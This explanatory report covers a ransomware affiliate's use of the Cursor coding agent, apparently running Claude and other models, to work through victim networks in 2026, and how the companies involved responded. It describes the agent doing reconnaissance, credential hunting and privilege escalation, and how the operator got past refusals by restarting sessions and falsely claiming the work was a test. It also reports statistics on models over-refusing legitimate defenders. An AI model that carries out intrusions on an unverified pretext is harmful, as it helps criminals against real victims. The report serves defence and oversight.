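# How Cursor and its model providers responded to the use of Cursor in ransomware attacks reported in August 2026

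## The attacks and the companies that had to respond

Between April and July 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal working with the ransomware group Aurora attacked more than twenty organisations, and in some of those attacks used Cursor, an AI coding tool, to work through the victims' networks. In the sessions known so far, Cursor was running a model from the AI company Anthropic. The news agency Reuters and two security companies, Gambit Security and CloudSEK, made the attacks public on 27 August 2026. By then Cursor belonged to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. Cursor, SpaceX and Anthropic did not answer Reuters's requests for comment.

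Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for unlocking them. The ransomware group Aurora, also spelled Aur0ra, also steals data and names organisations it is extorting on a leak site. Such groups work with affiliates, criminals who carry out break-ins with the group's software and share the ransom with it. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) puts the affiliates' share of Aurora's traced payments at 54 to 79 percent. CloudSEK (2026) judged with high confidence that the person behind these attacks was an affiliate rather than a broker who breaks in and sells the access. The attacker's files included Aurora's encryption program, and in the cases that became public, victims appeared on the leak site within a couple of months of the intrusion.

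### Cursor and its coding agent

Anysphere makes Cursor, a code editor in which software developers write and change code. Cursor includes a coding agent, an AI program that writes code and runs commands on a computer to carry out a task its user sets. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a technical question with text that a person then has to act on, an agent runs the command itself, reads the output and picks the next step. Developers use this to build and repair software. It is also useful to intruders, because much of their work inside a company's network consists of running a tool, reading its output, correcting a mistake and running it again.

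The agent reasons using an AI model. Cursor offers its own models and others from model providers, companies whose AI models power other companies' products. Gambit identified the model in the sessions it studied as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Ya Libnan's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals of Israeli startup used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack* (2026), a full reprint of the Reuters story under a garbled headline. Reuters described Sonnet 4.5 as more basic than Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5.

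### The route of a request

Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* says that one of the tasks the operator gave the agent was to report what rights a certain user had in a victim's network. A request like that normally takes the following path.

The operator types an instruction into Cursor on their own machine while signed in to a Cursor account. The program sends the instruction to Cursor's servers with the context the agent needs to understand it, such as the earlier conversation, parts of files and the results of previous commands. Cursor decides who may have an account and on what terms. It could, for instance, require proof of identity or authorisation before allowing sensitive security work, a practice called verified access.

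Cursor's servers add Cursor's own instructions and a description of the actions the agent can take to this material, then send the full prompt to the chosen model. Of the companies along the route, Cursor can most easily link the text to a customer, because it has the account, the payment details, the network address of the connection and, within the limits of its privacy promises, the earlier requests. It can run a classifier, an automated system that labels prompts, outputs or whole sessions as likely misuse. It can also block a request or close the account.

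Anthropic then runs the model on the prompt and has its own safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model or product from helping with harm. The model is trained to decline some requests, which is called a refusal, and Anthropic can run classifiers on prompts and outputs. Anthropic usually knows much less than Cursor about the person typing. Unless users connect their own Anthropic accounts, Anthropic's customer is Cursor, and many people's requests arrive through that one customer. Anthropic can block a reply, but to block a single user it needs Cursor's help or an identifier that Cursor passes along. Some customers also have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts and outputs, and this makes past misuse harder to find. It is unknown whether Aurora's sessions fell under such an arrangement.

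The model's reply contains a command, which travels back through Cursor's servers to the program on the operator's machine. The program runs the command, with or without asking the operator first. Cursor has a last chance to intervene here, since its own software runs the commands and could refuse certain ones. The output then becomes part of the next request. A single task can take many rounds, which gives Cursor and the model provider many chances to notice what is happening. Gambit counted hundreds of malicious operations in the sessions it read.

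The commands left the operator's side and, CloudSEK found, reached the victims through rented relay servers, mostly in Germany and the United States. Cursor's and Anthropic's servers never connected to the victims, so a victim's security team could see an intruder but would have had little reason to suspect a commercial coding tool. Cursor and Anthropic were handling text that would normally include the victim's user names and machine names, along with the operator's aims in plain language.

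Besides Anthropic's models, the group used Cursor's own model, Composer, and models from Musk's AI company xAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot in the attacks. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) summarises these findings by the security company Sophos, which examined traces of Cursor that it recovered in late August. Sophos found that the group relied almost exclusively on Anthropic at first and brought in the others later, possibly because it was moving from building tools to conducting intrusions. Markovic gives no figures for how the group divided the work among the models. When the group used Composer, Cursor was the maker of both the tool and the model, so it was also responsible for training the model to refuse.

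### How the attacks came to light

Gambit, a startup in Tel Aviv, found 28 chat sessions between one or more Aurora hackers and Cursor's agent on a server that the group had inadvertently left open to the internet, according to Satter's (2026) Reuters report, *Russian-Speaking Cybercriminals Used SpaceX’s Cursor AI Tool to Hack Seven Firms*. CloudSEK gives a more detailed description of its own find, the operator's home directory on a Linux machine, which anyone could read without a password. The directory held results filed by victim, stolen credentials, a history of typed commands, Cursor chat logs and Aurora's encryption program. Outsiders could read the conversations without obtaining them from Cursor or Anthropic because the operator's own files included copies.

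Gambit and CloudSEK seem to have worked separately, and The Hacker News calls their studies independent analyses, but Markovic notes that both apparently relied on the same exposed directory. If so, two teams read the same files in the same way, which is weaker evidence than two separate discoveries would be. Reuters journalists provided a different kind of check by reading portions of the chat data themselves and identifying six of the victims, none of whom Gambit had named.

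### What the agent did, and to whom

Reuters wrote that the hackers used Cursor "to help break in". In Gambit's narrower account, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, the operator brought in the agent after the initial compromise and gave it either working credentials or an existing route into the organisation. The two descriptions are compatible, since the agent sometimes used those credentials to connect to a victim's network. On this evidence, the agent did not find the first way in. Sophos likewise concluded that humans kept control of breaking in and of deploying the ransomware.

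Between those two stages, the agent mapped networks, checked what particular accounts could do, searched for passwords in shared folders, documents and backups, and tried to gain higher privileges, usually aiming for administrator rights over the whole network. Sometimes the operator named only the objective and left the method to the agent. At other times the operator specified a tool or told the agent to follow an attack plan it had drawn up earlier. Gambit's researchers found that most commands failed on the first attempt. The agent revised them, and some then worked, while others ended only in a report of what it had tried. Sophos describes a more capable assistant that moved from machine to machine with little human input and gained administrative control of some networks. Three of the victims whose networks it controlled later appeared on Aurora's leak site. The two accounts may differ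 because Sophos looked at attacks that ran on several models and Gambit at sessions that ran on one.

The victims were mostly ordinary commercial firms. The six that Reuters identified were a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German and an Italian manufacturer, an Argentine pharmaceutical distributor, a Scottish certification agency and a US title insurer. In CloudSEK's larger set of victims, manufacturing was the biggest sector, followed by food and agriculture, pharmaceutical and chemical distribution, and professional services. The United States had more victims than any other country. CloudSEK interpreted this spread as a sign that the operator was an opportunist who used whatever access was available. The operator avoided the Commonwealth of Independent States, the association of former Soviet republics that includes Russia. None of the targets in the files were there.

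### How many organisations

Three different totals are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Satter, for Reuters | At least seven companies | Firms that the hackers broke into with help from Cursor |
| Gambit, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it | Ten organisations | Targets against which the operator used Cursor's agent |
| CloudSEK | More than twenty organisations in nine countries, with domain-level or interactive access at seventeen | All the operator's recorded intrusions from April to July, with or without Cursor |

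"Domain-level" access means rights over the central directory that manages accounts and machines across a network, and "interactive" access means a live session on one of the victim's machines. At some of the remaining organisations, CloudSEK could confirm only that the operator held working credentials. Reuters's seven are probably among Gambit's ten, and Gambit's ten among CloudSEK's twenty or more, but neither security company has published a full list of names to check this against. The published counts therefore put the number of attacks involving Cursor at seven to ten. CloudSEK's findings do not show that hackers used Cursor against more than twenty organisations.

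Gambit also described a second cluster of activity with eight victims, which it tied to an Aurora operator with medium confidence. The tracking site Ransomware.Live listed 33 victims for Aurora as a whole by the end of August. None of these totals measures uplift, which is how much more, or how much faster, an attacker can do with AI than without it. Reuters could not establish how far the agent's help had made the break-ins possible, or whether every break-in led to stolen data and a ransom demand. When CloudSEK published, four of the organisations in its set had appeared on Aurora's leak site.

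### The dates that matter

The first of the 28 sessions took place on 8 April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine dates the last to 26 May, while OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks*, which also summarises Gambit's report, dates it to 21 May. Reuters also gives 21 May, and its journalists had seen part of the logs, so that date is better supported. The discrepancy matters little to any judgement of the companies, since both dates fall before SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere.

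The operator may have kept using Cursor for the attacks after the sessions that Gambit studied. CloudSEK's record of the operator runs to July and describes Cursor in active use for planning "in the final weeks". If that phrase refers to the end of the whole record, the operator was still using Cursor a month or more after the last of those sessions. This would be relevant to whether anyone had closed the operator's account in the meantime.

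Sophos had been in touch with Anthropic about criminal use of AI before the Aurora findings came out. In early June, Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) reported that the contact concerned an operation that used AI to develop malware and test it against security software. Sophos later concluded that the group behind Aurora had also used AI for such tests. The two cases may be the same, but this is speculation, and the earlier contact does not prove that Anthropic knew about the Cursor sessions.

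SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere in mid-June. The chat data was still online in July, and anyone who found the server could have read it. The purchase closed in August. Reuters, Gambit and CloudSEK published their reports on 27 August, fourteen weeks after the last of the 28 sessions. CloudSEK had held its report back until then so that national cyber-response teams and victims could hear first.

Headlines about "SpaceX's Cursor" reflect who owned the tool when they were published. SpaceX did not own Cursor while the sessions were running, and requests did not pass through its systems. Cursor and Anthropic had the chance to act during the attacks. SpaceX is responsible for what Cursor did from August on.

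Misuse like this requires a tool maker and a model provider to answer publicly for their products. Their models have to refuse harmful requests during a session, even from a user who, like Aurora's operator, passes off an intrusion as a penetration test, a break-in attempt authorised by the network's owner to find weaknesses. The companies also have to find and ban the accounts behind the misuse, change the safeguards that failed, and tell victims, authorities and the public what they have learned.

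## What Cursor, SpaceX and Anthropic said publicly

Cursor, SpaceX and Anthropic have made no known public statement about Aurora's use of Cursor. Reuters sought comment from all three for its story of 27 August 2026, but none returned its messages, according to the full text in Ya Libnan. Reuters then expanded the story to include CloudSEK's findings. The Canadian broadcaster BNN Bloomberg posted the new version, Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026), on its website at 5:53 p.m. Eastern time that day. It still recorded no reply from Cursor or SpaceX.

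Readers can infer less from an unanswered message than from a refusal to comment, because the companies may already have been looking into the sessions or may not have got to the message before the deadline. Reuters also heard nothing from Aurora or the six victims it had identified. Its story quotes only people who work for Gambit and the hackers, whose words come from the chat logs.

Infosecurity Magazine covered Gambit's study the next day without comment from any of the companies. Neither it nor Reuters reported whether Gambit had alerted Cursor or Anthropic before publishing.

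### Later statements

General web and news searches up to 5 December 2026 found no later statement on the case from Cursor, SpaceX or Anthropic. The searches did not go separately through Cursor's blog, user forum or product changelog, and did not cover executives' posts, SpaceX's investor filings or all of Anthropic's newsroom. They could have missed a short forum reply or changelog entry. They probably would have found a prominent announcement, since the outlets that covered the attacks would have had good reason to report it.

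The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems, lists the case as incident 1661 and links to three accounts, from Reuters, Gambit and CloudSEK. None comes from a company whose product the hackers used. This only weakly supports the result of the searches, because the catalogue depends on what people submit.

Cursor also offers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. No comment from these companies turned up either, although nobody searched specifically for one. OpenAI and Google had little reason to comment, since the recovered sessions ran on Claude and the other models Sophos found in the attacks did not come from either company. xAI had more reason, since its models were among those Sophos found.

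### Anthropic's threat report of September 2026

The closest thing to a public response is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who used Claude for harmful purposes. It covers activity in seven areas that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) covered the report on 10 September, two weeks after the Reuters story.

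| Area | Cases described |
|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Five main cases: Russian spies, affiliates of the data-theft group ShinyHunters, Chinese-speaking operators who searched for software flaws, a Russian-speaking extortionist and a French-speaking hacktivist |
| Influence operations | Nine campaigns, some of them for Russian state media and Iranian propaganda bodies |
| Surveillance | Ten cases, mostly involving states or their contractors |
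| Scams and fraud | One network of deceptive dating apps |
| Biological misuse | Five cases of research that could also serve weapons development |
| Conventional weapons | Six cases, from guided rockets in Yemen to purchasing for Russian defence customers |
| Distillation | Campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies to train their own models on Claude's output |

Anthropic says that in each case it disrupted the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". In the section on weapons, it explains that disrupting an operation meant banning every account it could link to the actor. For the ShinyHunters affiliates, it describes bans, measures to catch further misuse, and contact with governments, other companies and victims. It gives no separate account of what it did about the Russian-speaking extortionist.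 It also admits to setbacks, including a biological case in which an operator whose accounts it had banned regained access within days.

Aurora's sessions would fit the report's scope, because they took place in the period it covers and used Sonnet, one of the three Claude families whose misuse makes up almost all of the cases. Yet the report does not mention Cursor or Aurora. The missing names alone are weak evidence that the report leaves Aurora out, because Anthropic identifies the actors by its own code numbers. But none of its descriptions of those actors fits the Aurora operator.

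Anthropic describes no ransomware in the case of GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking extortionist who at first looks like the best candidate. This actor broke into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million by extortion or by selling the data. The actor then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, partly with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. Aurora's known victims were mostly in other industries.

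The ShinyHunters affiliates worked more like Aurora's operator. Anthropic describes intruders who gave the AI a general goal, such as making use of a stolen credential, and let it examine the network, write and run scripts, and repeat these steps until it had finished. Aurora's operator often used Cursor's agent in the same way. But the ShinyHunters affiliates stole data in bulk from software providers and other companies and threatened to leak it. Their victims included an airline and an energy company, and at least one of the operators spoke French. Anthropic therefore knew of this style of attack by September, but the similarity doesn't show that it knew of Aurora's sessions.

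The report's section on scams and fraud, which could also have included a ransomware case because the motive is money, describes only one case, in which a studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and write the messages of over 4,700 invented people. At least 25,000 real people talked with these personas during two weeks in April 2026. The rest of the report doesn't describe extortion by a ransomware group either.

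### What the omission means

The omission does not show that Anthropic did nothing about Aurora. Anthropic says that the cyber part presents only some of the operations it disrupted. It describes its cases as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it had identified, and says they are not typical misuse. Aurora's sessions may not have met that standard, because an intruder using an older model for familiar tasks could have seemed routine next to spies who had automated most of their operation.

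Another possible explanation is that Anthropic learned of the sessions from the publications of 27 August, which left it two weeks to investigate them before its own report came out. Cursor may also have dealt with the matter, since the operator was its user, leaving Anthropic with no enforcement of its own to describe.

The report did cover misuse through another company's product, however. One of the biological cases concerns a platform that gave dozens of researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. Anthropic also published embarrassing details, including cases in which Claude refused a request and then gave way. Aurora's absence from the report is therefore slight evidence that Anthropic had not investigated it by September, or had not thought the case important. It is not evidence that Anthropic left the accounts open. The claim that Anthropic disrupted every case in the report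 does not apply to Aurora, because Aurora is not one of those cases.

Anthropic publicly described its response in two earlier cases. Fortune (2025) reported on a large attack in which the hackers posed as a security firm doing defensive testing. Anthropic said it had mapped the operation over ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, notified the affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* describes an extortion case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. In response, Anthropic announced bans, an automated screening tool and a faster detection method, and said it had passed information to the authorities. Anthropic could close the accounts in those cases itself, but a comparable public statement on the Aurora case would need to come from Cursor, or from both companies together.

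A statement would count as evidence of action if it identified the Aurora sessions and gave the date Cursor or Anthropic closed the accounts. A ban in April could have protected later victims, but a ban in September would have come after all the recorded intrusions. Evidence could also come from a victim who confirmed receiving a warning from Cursor or Anthropic, or from Gambit or CloudSEK if either reported that one of the companies had asked for the logs. The operator's own files might contain a suspension notice or signs of a sudden move to a new account. Anthropic could also cover the case in its next threat report, since it has published cases that others found first. Its September report credits a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner for one investigation into influence operations and a tip from OpenAI for another.

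### Announcements with other causes

Anthropic locked some users out of their Claude accounts in the same week as the Reuters story. These users were victims of theft, not the hackers. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, explains that malware on their computers had copied their session cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in to a website. A thief with a stolen cookie can use the account as if they were the real user, without the password or the second login step.

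Anthropic signed the affected users out, which made the stolen cookies useless. It also removed their saved payment methods and refunded unauthorised charges. Its emails told them to clear the malware from their computers before changing their passwords, so that it couldn't steal the new ones. Zorz mentions one user who traced the infection to a pirated game from a Russian underground forum, which makes the case even easier to confuse with Aurora. But Anthropic took these steps to protect the owners of Claude accounts, and Aurora's operator accessed Claude through Cursor. No known evidence connects the two cases.

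Two headlines from the following days could also be mistaken for news of Anthropic's response to the Cursor attacks. On 1 September, *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) described new security rules at Anthropic. The incidents in the headline occurred in tests of Anthropic's own models, when AI systems went out of control. A day later, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) described a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Such monitoring could matter in a case like Aurora's, but Anthropic is not known to have linked the new system to the Cursor sessions.

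### Reasons for silence and what it costs

None of the three companies has explained its silence, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork. One plausible reason is an open investigation. A company tracing related accounts may not want the operator to learn what it has found, and the police may have asked it to wait. This reason was weaker after 27 August. Once Reuters, Gambit and CloudSEK had published, the operator knew that outsiders had read the logs, and confirming only that Cursor had closed an account would have revealed little more.

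The companies have privacy reasons to withhold details. Cursor makes promises to its users about their data, and Anthropic may have similar obligations to Cursor. The prompts also contained information about the victims, most of whom have not been publicly named. But a company can describe what it did without releasing any of this. Anthropic explained how it had responded in its biological cases while withholding the names of institutions, countries and disease agents.

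Legal risk may explain more of the companies' caution. Victims could sue, and a statement about when Cursor or Anthropic first noticed the sessions could be used as evidence of what the company knew during the attacks. SpaceX is a listed company, so its statements also reach investors. As a new owner, it may also have known little about what happened in the spring. This caution makes sense for the companies, but it does not protect the people whose networks Aurora entered.

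Cursor or Anthropic may hold records of sessions that outsiders have not seen, depending on what they stored. These could show victims which passwords the agent had found, or reveal a break-in that an organisation has not yet discovered. The lack of information harms Cursor's paying customers less than it harms victims, but customers cannot tell whether the false claim that worked on the agent in the spring would still work, or whether new restrictions affect their own authorised security tests.

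Silence also has a downside for the companies. If Cursor closed the operator's account in May, or if Anthropic's systems flagged the sessions, that company could improve how the public sees its conduct by saying so. Anthropic wrote in September that it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services", but it has made no such disclosure about Aurora.

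## Refusing harmful requests during a session

The model's refusals were the first safeguard Aurora's operator encountered. Eyal Sela, who directs threat intelligence at Gambit, told Reuters that the agent refused requests it deemed harmful or illegal a handful of times. According to the text in Ya Libnan, the operator almost always got past a refusal by restarting the conversation and claiming that the work was a test. The agent's recorded reasoning, the notes a model writes before it answers, shows that it treated the work as legal because of this false claim.

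There were only a handful of refusals in the 28 sessions, while Gambit counted hundreds of malicious operations, so most of the harmful requests evidently were not refused. Reuters does not give the exact number of refusals or say which requests caused them. The sessions ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which by August 2026 was older and less capable than Anthropic's best model. It is unknown how often Composer and the other models that Sophos found in the attacks refused harmful requests.

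### Permission the model cannot check

Penetration testers do much of what Aurora's operator asked the agent to do, because network owners want to know how far a criminal could get. They also use the same tools, including the publicly available ones that Infosecurity Magazine lists from the sessions. Clients often give testers an ordinary account to start from, so even the working credentials the operator supplied did not show that the job was a crime.

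An authorized security test differs from an intrusion in having a contract that names the systems, the dates and the person who approved the work. A user could show the model a contract, but the model could not reliably tell whether it was forged. The model could look up who owns a network, but not whether the user works for the owner. *AI coding agent as a tool for real attacks* reports that the operator forbade the agent some risky steps, such as locking users out of their accounts. Such limits don't prove that the work is authorized, because an intruder might set them to avoid notice, just as a tester would to avoid disrupting the client.

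The agent had some reason to doubt that this was a simulation. Simulations usually run on machines built for the purpose, while these sessions involved the networks of real companies in several countries. But training exercises sometimes use real company names, and real penetration tests take place on live networks, so the agent had more reason to ask about the work than to conclude that it was an attack.

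Starting over also removed evidence. After a restart, the request normally arrives without the earlier refusal or any sign that the user's explanation appeared only afterwards. The user can therefore keep trying with almost no penalty. If a model refuses a request nine times in ten and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41 percent after five attempts and 65 percent after ten. Real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse some requests every time, and a user who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts.

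A longer pattern also disappears. If the operator kept to one account, its history would have shown work inside about ten unrelated companies in six weeks, with several refusals. That would not have proved a crime, since honest security testers also have many clients and explain themselves when a model refuses, but it would have given a reviewer reason to ask for proof that the work was authorized.

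### How often current models get it wrong

A model can err by helping an attacker or by refusing a legitimate task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document on testing that accompanied Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, measures both errors. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards. Anthropic gave each 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 permitted ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each request ten times in Claude Code, without the extra safeguards that it may add in production.

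| Model | Malicious requests not refused | Permitted requests without successful help |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.3% | 3.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9.3% | 1.0% |

One request accounts for about 1.6 percentage points in either column, so most of the differences are too small to mean much. Opus 5 stands out for allowing more malicious requests and refusing almost no permitted ones. Sonnet 5 refused more of both. Anthropic had reported in June that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

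These figures are of little use for assessing a case like Aurora's. The permitted requests include running network reconnaissance tools and analysing the output of a penetration test, which is close to what Aurora's operator wanted, so a model with a perfect score could have helped with much of the same work. Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, also in the card, is more relevant. In it, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, although it refused more of the openly malicious requests.

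Sonnet 4.5 does not seem to have carried out openly harmful tasks unusually often. *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a community blog post that repeats Anthropic's figures, reports that it refused 86.08 percent of malicious tasks that involved operating a computer. In the September card, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71 percent of such tasks and Opus 5 refused 93.75 percent. The comparison is rough because Anthropic may have changed the test in between, but it suggests that a newer model alone would not have solved the problem.

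Independent tests found both errors in models from several developers. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four models, including a Claude Sonnet, a Gemini and a GPT model, attacked a test system 400 times. The task was described to them as authorised penetration testing, and no refusal lasted. The description was accurate, but the models could not confirm it.

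*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an officially approved network-defence competition, whose participants had a genuine right to help. The models refused 12.2 percent of the conversations. The rate was 19.5 percent for a model built with an emphasis on safety, 10.2 percent for a frontier model and 6.6 percent for an open-source one. The models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests without them, and the effect persisted when the user stated explicitly that the work was authorised. The two studies differ on how much a claim of permission helps. They used different models and tasks, but in both, the wording of a request affected the answer more than the user's actual authority did.

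*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's own refusals from blocks by a provider's classifier, which can stop a request before the model has answered, and from filters that check the finished answer. On one set of harmless prompts that look harmful, a classifier blocked 17.4 percent of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2 percent. Those prompts covered general topics rather than cybersecurity. The study's wider comparison of six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, found refusal rates of 59.7 to 98.4 percent on sets of harmful prompts and 15.2 to 45.2 percent on FalseReject, a difficult set of harmless ones.

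Classifiers can make repeated attempts much less likely to succeed. SC Media reported Anthropic's results for Fable 5, which came out in June with new classifiers for cyber misuse. An automated attacker had up to 400 turns per conversation and could go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded in 5.4 percent of attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6 percent against the older Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful evasion on more realistic ones. This test comes closest to matching Aurora's persistence, but it provides little evidence about Sonnet 4.5, which was not tested.

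### The available choices

Refusing all intrusion work would be the simplest rule to apply, because nobody would have to judge whether a user's story was true. But it would also hinder defenders, who need to reproduce attacks to fix the weaknesses behind them. Anthropic acknowledged this when it launched Fable 5, saying that the same queries can serve a security professional or an attacker and that blocking them would frustrate some legitimate users. A strict rule at one company also does less good if criminals can switch to another company's models, and Aurora's operators had used models from four developers.

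Accepting the user's word, by contrast, lets honest testers start at once, including freelancers and students who have no company to vouch for them. An AI company might reasonably allow this for tasks that give an attacker little help. But for work inside a live network, the rule doesn't protect anyone from a person willing to lie, and a ransomware affiliate has nothing to lose by lying.

With verified access, the provider decides whether to trust a customer before the conversation begins, then relaxes its safeguards for those it approves. A criminal would need a forged identity, a complicit company or a stolen account, any of which takes more effort to get than writing a sentence in a prompt. However, the check is slow and excludes people who cannot supply the documents. It also confirms only who the customer is, not whether they have permission to enter a particular network. A dishonest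 employee at an approved firm could still attack a company that never hired the firm, although investigators would know which customer to look at first.

A provider can also consider an account's history along with the current request. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to refuse a broader range of risky requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This lets most people work undisturbed and makes a user's later requests more likely to be refused after failed attempts. But a new account has no history, an innocent tester who is wrongly flagged can keep facing refusals on later jobs, and someone has to store and examine what users write. Monitoring across sessions also requires Cursor and Anthropic to combine what they know about a user.

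These measures work best together. A provider could help everyone with low-risk security tasks, check the account's history for repeated attempts, and help only verified customers with work inside live networks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes do some of this.

### Who qualifies for verified access

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two.

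| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals with paid access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, building attack tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
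| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and repairing code |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access must show a recognised accreditation or similar proof of its work. A smaller firm can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Testing for clients requires a separate approval from Anthropic.

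OpenAI requires individuals to verify their identity and protect their accounts with a physical security key. It restricts Daybreak to systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test. OpenAI and Anthropic still rely on the customer's word that they may test a particular target, but both know who the customer is. Anthropic prohibits extortion in every tier and normally requires customers to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations have an exemption that lets them use the programme under zero data retention.

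Anthropic can also reject applicants whose identity or work it cannot confirm, and it lists the risk that others could divert the model's abilities as another consideration. An affiliate who applied openly for penetration testing access would probably fail these checks.

Anthropic also has a way to help defenders without giving them direct access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published six days before the Reuters story, argued that direct access poses the greatest risk because it lets a malicious user steer the model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 inside products that return only a finished result, such as a suggested repair. This suits someone who wants to fix their own code, but a penetration tester usually needs to direct the work step by step.

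### Verified access through Cursor

According to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, as it stood in August 2026, only organisations on the Enterprise plan can apply to Anthropic's programme through Cursor. An administrator submits the application, and if Anthropic approves it, the organisation can turn off the cyber safeguards for a chosen group of employees. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program* confirms that people on individual plans cannot apply this way.

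This route probably did not exist when the 28 sessions took place. In June, developers of security software complained in the forum thread *Cyber blocks* that Anthropic's restrictions had made Opus 4.8 almost unusable for them in Cursor. They were told that Cursor was still working on verified access. A copy of Cursor's documentation that Tech Dev Notes (2026) dates to 26 June includes instructions for applying. Cursor therefore added the option before the attacks became public, so it was not a response to the Reuters story.

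Aurora's operator did not need verified access. Cursor's August page lists the option for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but not for Sonnet 4.5, and describes the cyber safeguards as applying to the latest generations of Opus. Verified access protects against a false claim only if unverified users cannot get the same help from another model in Cursor's menu. In the recovered sessions, an older model gave that help.

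Cursor also stresses on its page that blocks on Claude come from Anthropic's API, through which Cursor sends requests, and not from Cursor itself. With an Enterprise application, Anthropic at least knows which organisation is asking. No comparable check is known to have applied to the account that Aurora's operator used.

Daybreak does not extend to Cursor's customers. OpenAI forbids approved organisations from sharing their access with outside users or building it into products for them, and offers Daybreak mainly through ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its own API. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), published the day after the Reuters story, proposed to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and ruled out providing new ones. It cited Cursor's change of owner and past breaches of contract by Musk's companies, and did not mention Aurora.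 The market research firm IDC (2026) expected developers to keep access to supported OpenAI models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts.

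## Finding and banning the accounts

Neither Cursor nor Anthropic has announced a ban on the account that Aurora's operator used, and no known report on the attacks mentions one. CloudSEK's record is weak evidence that no lasting ban took effect in the spring, because the operator may still have been using Cursor, through the original account or a new one, weeks after the last of the 28 sessions.

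To ban someone, a company first has to notice the activity, through a classifier, a human reviewer or an outside tip. It then has to link the session to an account, and to any other accounts the same person holds, and decide whether the evidence is good enough. After cutting off access, it has to watch for the person coming back. Cursor and Anthropic each have only part of the information needed to do this.

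### What each company can see

According to Cursor's *Privacy Policy*, the company collects a user's name, email address and payment information, along with prompts and the model's replies. It logs the user's device, internet provider, IP address and times of use. It also estimates the user's location, partly to spot unusual logins. Cursor may use this data to detect and investigate abuse. A different contract applies when an employer provides the account.

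A criminal can enter a false name or pay with a stolen card, but the records still help to find linked accounts, since two accounts under different names may share a card, a device or an address. Each of the two companies knows roughly the following about a user who has not connected a personal Anthropic account.

| Information | Cursor | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email address, payment details | Yes | Not normally |
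| IP address and device | Yes | Not normally |
| Prompts and replies | Yes | Yes, for requests to Claude |
| Requests to other developers' models | Yes | No |
| The user's earlier sessions | Yes, if stored | Only if stored and linked to the user |
| Similar misuse outside Cursor | No | Yes, if it involves Claude |

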